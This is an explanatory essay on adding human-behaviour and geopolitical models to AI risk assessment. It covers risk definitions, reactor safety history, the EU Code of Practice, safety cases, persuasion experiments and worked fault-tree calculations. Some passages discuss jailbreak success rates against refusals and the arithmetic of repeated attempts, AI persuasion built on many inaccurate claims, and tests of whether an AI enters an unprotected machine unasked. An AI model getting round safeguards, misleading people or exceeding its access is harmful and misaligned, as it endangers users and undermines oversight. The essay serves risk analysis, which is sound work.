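# Integrating models of human behaviour and state power into AI risk assessment

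## Technical tests, human behaviour and state power in a risk estimate

AI risk assessment means estimating what harm an AI system could lead to, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. Developers, government institutes and independent evaluators rely mainly on tests of the system itself. They check, for instance, whether it can find exploitable flaws in software or tends to mislead its users.

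Such tests leave out much of what determines whether harm follows. A criminal has to want to use the system and be able to. An operator may overlook a warning. A government may rush a system into service because it expects a rival to do the same. The proposal discussed here is to add models of human behaviour and of relations between states to the test results, and to base the risk estimate on all of them. The idea is older than modern AI. Engineers who assessed nuclear reactors in the 1970s included the people running the plant in their calculations.

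### What risk means

A definition that engineering courses still teach comes from two American consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke a risk analysis down into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? An analyst answers them by listing scenarios and giving each one a probability and a measure of damage. The risk R is the whole list, a set of triplets:

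R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is its consequence. Formally, a hazard is the same list without the probabilities. In their illustration, the ocean is a hazard because it exists as a source of danger. Crossing it in a rowboat carries great risk, but the liner Queen Elizabeth is a safeguard that makes the risk small.

Suppose criminals might use a language model to attack a hospital's computer network. An analyst could write the risk for one year as follows (the figures are invented).

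| Scenario | Probability | Days without patient records | Probability of this much damage or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders lock one department's files | 0.10 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Intruders lock the whole network | 0.03 | 7 | 0.04 |
| Intruders lock the network and destroy the backups | 0.01 | 30 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up the probabilities from the bottom. Plotting it against the damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick called the risk curve, and for them the curve is the risk. A shorter formula, probability times consequence, is also widely used. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an online engineering textbook, gives it before the more general set of scenarios. For the hospital, the formula gives an expected loss of 0.61 days. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading because it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. A manager who saw only the 0.61 would not know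 about the one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a month.

Suppose that testers give the model a copy of the hospital's software, and it breaks in on seven attempts out of ten. This capability test is most directly relevant to what can go wrong, because it shows that the attack is possible and belongs on the list. It is only partly relevant to likelihood, because 0.7 is the chance of success once somebody competent makes the attempt. The 0.14 in the table also assumes that criminals try twice a year and that the hospital's defenders miss one intrusion in ten (2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.14). If criminals tried twenty times a year and defenders missed half of the intrusions, there would be seven successful attacks a year with the same test result, fifty times as many. Both calculations assume that the three factors do not rise and fall together. The test does not measure consequences, since the length of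 the outage depends on the backups and the hospital's staff.

There is no long record of such attacks from which to estimate the missing numbers. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the measurable result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which they calibrated against a lottery. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.632 is as confident as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a basket of a thousand. On this view, a shortage of data is a reason to use probabilities. Kaplan and Garrick also responded to critics of reactor studies, who had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete. They added an "other" category, with its own probability, for everything the analyst has not thought of, though it is unclear how well anyone can judge that probability.

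### Systems, people and states

A *technical evaluation* tests what an AI system can do (its capabilities) and what it tends to do (its propensities). The seven break-ins out of ten measure a capability. To measure a propensity, testers might give the system an ordinary maintenance job, leave a neighbouring machine unprotected and record how often the system enters it without being asked.

A *human-factors model* describes, with or without numbers, how people and organisations behave and err when they use, oversee or misuse a system. An early example comes from a study of reactor accidents that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explains that a valve that should be open might be closed when it is needed because it failed, because a crew had shut it for a test, or because an operator had forgotten to reopen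 it after the previous test. Each cause has the same effect on the plant. Analysts of the time often ignored the human causes, but the study assigned them probabilities, and in certain cases they contributed far more to the failure of a safety system than the hardware did. A counterpart in AI would be an estimate of how often a reviewer who approves an AI agent's actions all day lets a bad one through.

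A *geopolitical model* describes, again with or without numbers, how states and their leaders compete, cooperate and escalate. Such models differ, for example, on how a government responds when it discovers that a rival has broken into its networks. On one account, cyber operations push states towards open conflict. Chatham House, an institute for international affairs in London, reports that many experts disagree, because such operations are covert and often reversible and so may give leaders a way to respond short of a military strike. Depending on which model they use, assessors can therefore reach opposite conclusions about how AI-assisted hacking affects the risk of war, even from identical test results for the AI system.

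The boundaries between these categories are rough. An uplift study, for instance, compares what people achieve with and without an AI system, so it tests both the system and its users.

### From reactor control rooms to AI

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, was the first full-scope use of probabilistic risk assessment, according to the NRC. This method examines both the probability of an accident and its possible consequences. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission directed the study, which took three years and cost $3 million. They started from fault trees, which NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed to show how single failures combine to make a system fail.

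The analysts included human actions in these diagrams alongside pumps and relays. They treated several errors as linked if one operator could make them all. They gave each human error a range of probabilities instead of a single value, to allow for tiredness, confusion and differences between individuals. They considered results accurate to about a factor of ten good enough for assessing risk.

The study was poorly received, as the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, describes in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found some of the calculations indefensible, and it criticized the executive summary for neglecting the uncertainty in the figures. The NRC disavowed the summary and told its staff to use the technique with caution. Two months later, in 1979, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had an accident that involved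 a small loss of coolant and operator error. The study had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. A single accident could not confirm the study's probabilities, but it was good evidence for keeping operators in the analysis, and the commissions that investigated it called for more risk assessment. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) then expanded the study's treatment of human error into a manual for other analysts.

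Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) applied this way of thinking to AI in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They drew on system safety, a school of engineering that grew out of dissatisfaction with checking components one at a time. The older approach examines how each part can fail and treats the combined findings as an assessment of the whole. It suits a confined industrial process but works much less well where software and people interact freely, because their interaction may be dangerous even when every part works as designed.

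They proposed to evaluate AI systems at three layers, and they used misinformation to show the difference:

- At the *capability* layer, evaluators ask whether a system is likely to produce false statements.
- At the *human interaction* layer, they ask whether people believe those statements, which may depend on who is using the system and on whether the application labels its content as synthetic.
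- At the *systemic impact* layer, they ask what happens to public knowledge or to trust in the media. Norms of information sharing matter here, as does the existence of institutions that check facts.

Weidinger and colleagues called capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient", because whether a capability leads to harm depends on context. The layers of evaluation don't have to be done in order, so different teams can work on them at the same time. The layers also influence each other. For example, the opinions of the people who label training data affect what a system does.

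The scheme covers most of this subject, though its categories do not exactly match the ones above. Tests of capability and propensity both fall in the first layer. Human-factors models belong largely to the second, but an organisation's habits can also affect a whole society. Geopolitical models fit most naturally in the third. However, the misinformation example concerns a society's institutions and leaves out how governments watch and react to one another, which a geopolitical model has to describe.

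### What the EU Code of Practice asks

Part of this thinking has since entered official guidance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the Code, published on 10 July 2025, as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Companies may also comply by other means. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission is to start enforcing them a year later.

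*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies to the most advanced models, those "with systemic risk". The nine independent experts who led its drafting assumed that it would bind some five to fifteen companies. A signatory has to identify the systemic risks of its model and develop scenarios for each. The signatory also has to gather information that does not depend on the particular model, and the suggested methods include expert panels, forecasts and the study of past incidents.

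The chapter's appendices, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, set out where systemic risks may come from. Two lists cover the capabilities and the propensities of models. A third, Appendix 1.3.3, goes well beyond anything that a test of the model could measure. It includes:

- the level of human oversight;
- the balance between offence and defence, including the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors";
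- the vulnerability of the social or ecological environment that the model might affect.

The first of these requires a model of overseers, and the second requires a model of attackers. No entry mentions rivalry between states, although the drafters left the list open to additions.

The Code's rules on testing also depend on assumptions about people. Evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as skilfully as the misusers in the relevant scenario could, so somebody first has to decide how skilled those misusers are. The rules on protecting models from theft describe a non-state attacker as roughly a team of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, but the Code contains no comparable profile of the people who might misuse a model after its release.

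Measure 3.3 requires signatories to model each systemic risk, which the glossary explains as specifying the pathways by which the risk might materialise. Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, either as a probability distribution or in another form, such as a verbal score of "moderate". Both measures require methods that are at least "state of the art". The glossary defines that phrase only in general terms, as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice, and the Code doesn't name any qualifying method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reported that the field has no consensus on what the state of the art is. A company can therefore meet the wording of these measures with anything from a full calculation to a verbal score supported by reasons,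 and outsiders have no agreed standard for challenging its choice.

Measure 4.1, which covers the decision whether a risk is acceptable, again focuses on the model. Signatories must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and *may* add propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. The tiers must also be measurable, a condition that a test score meets far more easily than a judgement about the motives of criminals. Signatories must still take their risk modelling and estimates into account when they judge acceptability, and must include a safety margin. But a company may define its tiers by capability thresholds alone, and the Code does not specify how far a change in, say, the number of likely attackers should affect its decision.

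### Objections to the wider estimate

Critics give three reasons for not including human behaviour and state power in a risk estimate. They doubt that anyone can predict human and political behaviour well enough for the resulting figures to be trustworthy. They argue that an assessor who includes society and world politics has no principled way to decide what to leave out. They also hold that such models need more data, expertise and time than an assessor has before a decision is due.

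## Deciding whether technical tests are enough

Modelling people and states is slow and uncertain, so an assessor has good reason to skip it when tests of the AI system can settle the question. The most careful attempts to show when tests are enough come from work on *safety cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers write them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and since 2024 several research groups have adapted the format to AI.

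### The case for testing the system alone

An *inability argument* is the claim that a system is safe in some respect because it cannot do what the harm requires, whoever uses it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the simplest and best understood reason for expecting a system not to behave in a certain way. It distinguishes inability arguments from *control* arguments, in which the system may have the dangerous capability but safeguards prevent its use, and *trustworthiness* arguments, in which the system could cause the harm but consistently behaves well.

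*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual steps of an inability argument:

1. A red team (testers who play the part of attackers) works out how users, or the AI system itself, could cause unacceptable harm if nobody restricted the system.
2. The red team designs *proxy tasks*, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those plans either.
3. Developers train the system further on the proxy tasks, for example with human demonstrations, to bring out any hidden ability.
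4. If the system still fails, they conclude that it is too weak to be dangerous.

The conclusion holds only if the red team is about as inventive as the real users, and if the system stays incapable when people modify it. If both are true, the conclusion applies to a stolen copy as well as the official product, and it requires no knowledge of psychology or politics. If a model cannot help anyone break into a hospital's network, the developer does not need to know how many criminals would like to try, or whether a government would order such an attack in a crisis.

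Another advantage of tests is that people can repeat them, which they can't do with a year of decisions by criminals or heads of government. A second laboratory can run the same tasks on the same model, and the developer can run them again after each update.

An assessor who knows little about the likely users can also assume the worst case, a user who is skilled, determined and well funded. If the system adds nothing to what this user could already do, weaker users are unlikely to be a problem.

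An inability argument still includes some assumptions about people. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a "technical non-expert" who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Developers have to show that the AI system does not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker. They set the system exercises in which it must break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden string of characters. To choose the pass mark, they need to know how well real non-experts and apprentices would score with only internet search. Volunteers who take the exercises to provide this data may not have the motivation of real attackers or face the same practical constraints. Goemans and colleagues warned that a lack of reliable human data makes the whole argument less credible.

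Goemans and colleagues also listed several ways in which the argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure may pick tasks that the system does badly. A state may own a private collection of software flaws and could use it to train a model further than the evaluators managed to. New kinds of attack will not appear in any test, so the developer has to monitor for them after release. The template concerns attackers' skill, and they left for later research the possibility that AI makes attacks more frequent without making anyone more skilled.

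### Capabilities as sources of risk

The opposing view is that capability tests measure the wrong quantity. In a recent workshop report, Jackson and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that a score on a hacking benchmark does not measure how likely or how large a harm would be, and should instead be one input to a risk model.

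Relying on the score can lead to overestimating or underestimating changes in risk, as Jackson and colleagues pointed out. Suppose that a model finds software flaws twice as often as its predecessor, but criminals already have more flaws than they can use and mainly struggle to collect ransoms. The score doubles, but the risk hardly changes. Now suppose that the next model is no better at finding flaws but lets one criminal run a hundred attacks at once. The risk may rise a great deal even though the score stays the same. Jackson and colleagues listed this higher throughput as one way AI adds to cyber risk, along with better odds at each step of an attack, lower barriers for novices and easier coordination between the steps.

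The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They used the example of phishing, in which criminals send an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the criminal never shows to the model. A developer could prevent this misuse only by making the model refuse to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted most defences to be outside the model, in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses. They also recommended estimating *marginal risk*, the risk a system adds to what would exist anyway.

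They admitted exceptions such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so testing a model's output for it is informative in itself. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that developers should sometimes make safety interventions in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. This reply is about where to place defences, and it is compatible with the claim that the size of the risk depends on context. For example, a filter inside the model might be the cheapest protection against phishing even though the damage from phishing depends on criminals and recipients.

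The argument also applies to accidents. Traditional safety engineers assess a product in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" work on general-purpose models, which mostly looks at factors beyond any specific application. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) examines several real downstream failures. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator had been looking at a phone. Uber's managers could check how operators behaved but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board gave the company's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in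 2016, the driver could have overridden the car at any moment but did not react in time. Investigators listed overreliance on automation among the main causes.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, drew a similar lesson from aviation. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 was safe because it had worked well in a military tanker. But the subsystem differed in important ways in the new aircraft, nobody told the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues consider benchmark results necessary but not enough to establish safety, much as Weidinger and colleagues judged capability tests.

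These cases show that a tested component can still be part of a disaster, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose cases where something had gone wrong.

They also leave the inability argument largely intact, at least for misuse. The number of criminals and the quality of the email scanners mattered only because the phishing model could write a convincing email. If it could not, every attempt would fail, however many there were. But inability protects people only from harms that require the system to have skill, and it makes some other harms more likely. The car in the Uber crash, for example, was dangerous partly because it could not recognise a pedestrian.

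### Weaker inability arguments in 2026

In November 2024, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) reported that developers relied primarily on inability arguments to suggest that their systems would not cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched a possible case of this kind, in which the developer names several capability red lines and provides evidence that the system has not crossed them. Less than two years later, some of the largest developers could no longer make such a case for their best models.

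The clearest example is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's policy for ranking dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, includes a "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. An inability argument requires the developer to rule that out, so the announcement was already enough to defeat one. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) firmly designated Astra as Critical, the first designation at this level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and develop attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction.

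OpenAI released the model two days later with stronger protections, replacing an inability argument with a control argument. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that the safeguards are meant to stop malicious users and prevent the model from taking unauthorised actions by itself. According to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

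Refusal differs from inability because anyone who gets past a refusal can still use the capability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes both as "intrinsic" arguments, which obscures the difference. If 8.5% of prohibited requests get through and each try is independent, somebody who tries eight times has about an even chance of at least one success, and twenty tries raise the chance to 83%. Real tries are not independent, OpenAI can close suspicious accounts, and a request that gets through is not yet a successful attack. Still, users' persistence affects the risk when a safety case relies on refusal rather than inability.

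The way a company sells a model can change too. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. The appendix covers "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Such agents create more occasions for misuse or error than a chatbot that only responds to questions, even if the model's capabilities are unchanged.

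The inability argument has weakened in chemistry and biology. Anthropic distinguishes CB-1 capabilities, which relate to the synthesis of known weapons, from CB-2 capabilities, which relate to novel ones. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the later Claude Mythos 5.1. In June, however, it had called this judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

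The surviving part of the argument depends heavily on people. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 finding, describes the CB-2 question as whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of extremely specialised experts. It points out that the answer depends heavily on evaluations that require a lot of human labour. For Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, Anthropic stated its finding in terms of *uplift*, the gain in what people achieve by using the system. The company considered the uplift limited for those who could not otherwise develop such weapons. To reach this kind of conclusion, an assessor has to specify who would be using the system.

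None of this affects weaker systems. A small model that fails every relevant task, even after determined efforts to train it, is still a good candidate for an inability argument.

### Persuasion and the need for human subjects

Testers can check whether a model has broken into a computer by examining the computer, but they need human participants to check whether it has persuaded somebody. A technical evaluation of manipulation is therefore also an experiment on human behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough such evaluation so far. It reports four experiments, run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

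In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the position again. The persuader was either a human or one of several AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, except for the random online workers, who competed for a £10 bonus.

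| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

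The coaching lasted about eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers then limited the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and the number of factual claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. This suggests that limits on speed and length might reduce the AI's persuasive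 advantage, and that it would be unwise for risk assessors to count on readers to notice falsehoods.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

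Much of this advantage did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. An assessor who used only the immediate result would overstate the lasting change in opinion almost sevenfold. (The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, unlike the main experiments.)

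Even the later figure is not an estimate of harm to something like an election. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger, and few voters will spend 14 minutes discussing politics with one. Hackenburg and colleagues noted that for mass persuasion, the number of people reached can matter more than the effect on each person. They added that any prediction requires assumptions about who has access to the best models, whom those users target and what obstacles they meet.

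The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026, so they did not include the models released over the summer. Human experiments also take months, and developers now release new models faster than that.

### A rule for deciding

An assessor can often find out whether the human inputs matter before spending much time on them. The assessor calculates the risk twice, once with the lowest plausible value of the uncertain human input and once with the highest, and compares both results with the highest risk the decision-maker would accept.

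Suppose a regulator will tolerate at most 0.01 successful attacks a year on a certain kind of target, or one a century (all figures here are invented). Nobody knows how often attackers would try with the AI system's help, but experts are confident that it would be between 1 and 10 times a year. The expected number of successful attacks a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, which technical tests provide.

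| Chance of success per attempt | Successful attacks a year with 1 attempt | Successful attacks a year with 10 attempts | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | Stop: technical tests suffice |
| 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.03 | Study the number of attempts |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 | Mitigate without more modelling |

In the first row, even the highest estimate is a tenth of the limit, so a better model of attackers could not change the decision. In the last row, even the lowest estimate is twice the limit, so more research on attackers would only delay the safeguards.

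In the middle row, whether the risk is acceptable depends on human behaviour. It is acceptable with one attempt a year but not with ten. The risk reaches the acceptable limit at 0.01 ÷ 0.003, or about 3.3 attempts a year, so the assessor only has to judge whether attempts are likely to exceed three a year, which does not require a precise forecast. This partly answers the objection that such models demand too much data.

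In general, if the limit is L expected successes a year and there are between *a* and *b* attempts a year, technical tests are enough when the chance of success per attempt is at most L/*b*, and mitigation is necessary when it is above L/*a*. Here the two thresholds are 0.001 and 0.01. Between them, the decision depends on the human input, which is the number of attempts. The more precisely the assessor knows that number, the closer the thresholds are and the fewer cases fall between them.

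Even in the first row, the rule depends on assumptions about people. The assessor has to justify the figure of ten attempts for the world after the system's release. If the system makes attacks easier, more people may try. A range based on quiet years may also be too narrow if a war leads state hackers to join in. The estimated chance of success has to allow for the same changes, because a state's hackers would succeed more often than the novices in a test. If the assessor cannot set a credible upper bound on the number of attempts, only a near-zero chance of success justifies stopping at technical tests.

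Showing that the chance of success is near zero takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.001, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes, and ten times as many for 0.0001. Safeguards that stopped 98% of the attacks in the last row would reduce the chance of success to 0.0004 and the highest estimate to 0.004, well below the limit. But the 98% figure would then need to be tested against people who adapt to the safeguards.

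Some researchers would object to using numbers here at all. Goemans and colleagues used a qualitative threshold in their template because they thought nobody could yet evaluate quantitative thresholds reliably, and that numbers would suggest more rigour than the field had. This is a good reason to distrust an estimate that falls just below the limit, but a weaker reason to distrust one whose whole range lies far to one side of it.

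A more practical obstacle is that there is usually no defined limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. An assessor without a limit can still report the range. For the middle row, any limit of 0.03 or more would permit release and any limit below 0.003 would rule it out, whatever the attackers do. Only a company or regulator whose limit falls between these values needs to know more about the attackers.

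## Drawing the path from system to harm and calculating along it

If technical tests cannot establish whether a system is acceptable, the assessor has to work out how its abilities combine with the actions of people and governments. The standard method is to draw a *risk pathway*, the chain of events and conditions that leads from a property of the system to a harm, and estimate the likelihood of each step.

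In an invented case, 200 groups could use an AI system to attack a country's electricity network. In a calm year, each group has a 1% chance of making an attempt, and each attempt has a 3% chance of giving the attackers control of part of the network. The network's staff then try to shut the attackers out and restore the controls from backups. Half of the time they fail, and a long blackout follows. Technical tests help estimate the 3%, but the other figures depend mostly on the attackers and the staff.

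### Forward and backward tracing

An *event tree* starts with an initiating event and follows it forward, branching wherever more than one outcome is possible. In the electricity case, 200 groups each have a 1% chance of attempting an intrusion in a given year, which gives an average of 2 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 3% chance of success, so there are 0.06 successful intrusions a year on average. Half of those lead to a blackout, which gives 0.03 blackouts a year, or about one every 33 years.

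Each probability in the tree applies only if the earlier steps have happened. The 0.5, for instance, is the chance that staff fail against attackers who have already got past the other defences. That chance may be much higher than the staff's failure rate in drills.

Human decisions become branches of the tree. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a developer that releases a model capable of convincing phishing schemes without sufficient safeguards. The first branch is whether anybody adapts the model for attacks. If somebody does, the second is whether existing defences detect the new method, and if they don't, the third is whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The first branch depends on motive and the second partly on the defenders' competence, so testing the model alone cannot establish either probability.

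A *fault tree* runs in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with the harm and asks what must have gone wrong, joining the causes with AND and OR. A blackout requires an intrusion AND a failed response. The response fails if the staff miss the alarm OR the backups do not work. Suppose that the staff miss the alarm with probability 0.375 and the backups fail with probability 0.2. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

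1 − (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.5

The 0.5 in the event tree could come from a fault tree. Analysts often combine the two diagrams this way, using fault trees to calculate the probabilities for an event tree's branches.

Fault trees also help an assessor decide what to estimate first. A *minimal cut set* is a combination of failures just sufficient to cause the harm. The two sets here are an intrusion with a missed alarm and an intrusion with unusable backups. Touzet and colleagues recommend prioritising these sets for measurement and new safeguards. A missed alarm is almost twice as likely as a backup failure, so the staff deserve attention before the backups.

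Both diagrams can represent human error more easily than human intention. A stable failure rate may describe well enough how often employees miss an alarm because of fatigue or similar causes, but attackers learn. Touzet and colleagues point out that a phisher whose first 100 attempts have failed will design the next one differently, so a model that treats all attempts as independent and alike underestimates the chance of an eventual breach. The 3% in the electricity case has the same weakness if the groups learn from their own or each other's failures.

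The most detailed attempt to adapt these methods to AI comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research organisation. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, divide a risk pathway into six elements. Their own examples of each element fit together into a path for the electricity case:

- a *source aspect*, meaning a capability, a field of knowledge or a form of access that the AI system has, such as knowledge of coding;
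- a hazard close to that source, such as the bypassing of security controls;
- *intermediate steps*, such as unauthorised commands to industrial control systems;
- *propagation operators*, the mechanisms that carry the risk from one step to the next, such as targeted misuse;
- a hazard close to the harm, such as the infiltration of power grid controls;
- a *terminal aspect*, the area of life that suffers, such as a society's infrastructure.

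Much of the human behaviour in a pathway enters through the propagation operators. These include targeted misuse, careless use, small harms that accumulate, and "correlation", in which many users or copies of a system make the same bad decision. In one worked example, careless developers use a model to write insecure code, and automated scripts exploit the flaws. The same weaknesses spread across critical infrastructure, and because the police cannot see how people are using the system, coordinated attacks eventually cause economic damage. Wisakanto and colleagues expect assessors to estimate such social steps usually by structured expert judgement, supported by historical parallels, because direct measurement is often impossible.

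They recommend tracing each pathway in both directions. Working forward from a capability can reveal uses that nobody had connected with a harm. Working backward from a harm keeps the analysis on outcomes that matter and can bring up conditions that have little to do with the AI system. An assessor who started from the blackout would soon consider the backups, but might never think of them when starting from the model's hacking skills.

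To estimate the likelihood of a whole pathway, Wisakanto and colleagues multiply conditional probabilities. In simplified form:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misuse occurs)

A test result informs only one factor in this product. Suppose testers get past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts. Wisakanto and colleagues would consider how closely the test resembled real misuse, then use the 30% as partial evidence in estimating the step where a user circumvents the safeguards. They would then combine that estimate with those for the other steps.

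They do not expect precise answers, so they ask assessors to place each scenario in one of nine broad likelihood bands, from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds beyond one in a trillion, and at one of six levels of severity. They also warn that one step may influence later ones in ways the simple sequence does not capture.

### When a crisis changes several steps

Suppose a serious international crisis happens one year in ten. Some of the 200 groups work for governments or sympathise with them, so in a crisis the chance that a group attacks rises from 1% to 5%. The network's staff are dealing with several emergencies at once, so their chance of missing the alarm doubles to 0.75. The backups are as reliable as before, so the fault tree gives a probability of response failure of 1 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.8.

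| | Calm year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all years | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that a group makes an attempt | 1% | 5% |
| Attempts by 200 groups | 2 | 10 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 3% | 3% |
| Successful intrusions | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the response fails | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Blackouts a year | 0.03 | 0.24 |

A crisis year is eight times as dangerous as a calm one, although the AI system is the same and the attackers are no more skilful. The long-run average is:

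0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.027 + 0.024 = 0.051 blackouts a year

Crisis years are a tenth of all years but account for 47% of the blackouts (0.024 ÷ 0.051).

An assessor in a hurry might average each input first and then multiply. The average chance of an attempt is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%, and the average chance of a failed response is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. Multiplying these gives:

200 × 0.014 × 0.03 × 0.53 = 0.0445 blackouts a year

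This is 13% too low. The error comes from *dependence*, the tendency of two inputs to be high or low together. The extra attempts come in the years when the staff are least able to cope, but the averaged calculation combines them with the staff's average ability to cope.

Dependence can also cause an overestimate. If a crisis put the staff on alert and reduced their failure rate to 0.3, the correct average would be 0.036, but multiplying the averaged inputs would give 0.040. An assessor therefore has to know how the staff behave under pressure to tell whether multiplying the averages gives a result that is too high or too low.

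An error of 13% would reverse the decision if the highest acceptable risk were 0.05 blackouts a year, though nobody should trust inputs like these to within 13%. On the scale of Wisakanto and colleagues, 0.0445 and 0.051 fall into the same band. The difference between calm and crisis years is more robust, since a crisis year has about a 21% chance of at least one blackout, which puts it in a higher band than a calm year, at 3%.

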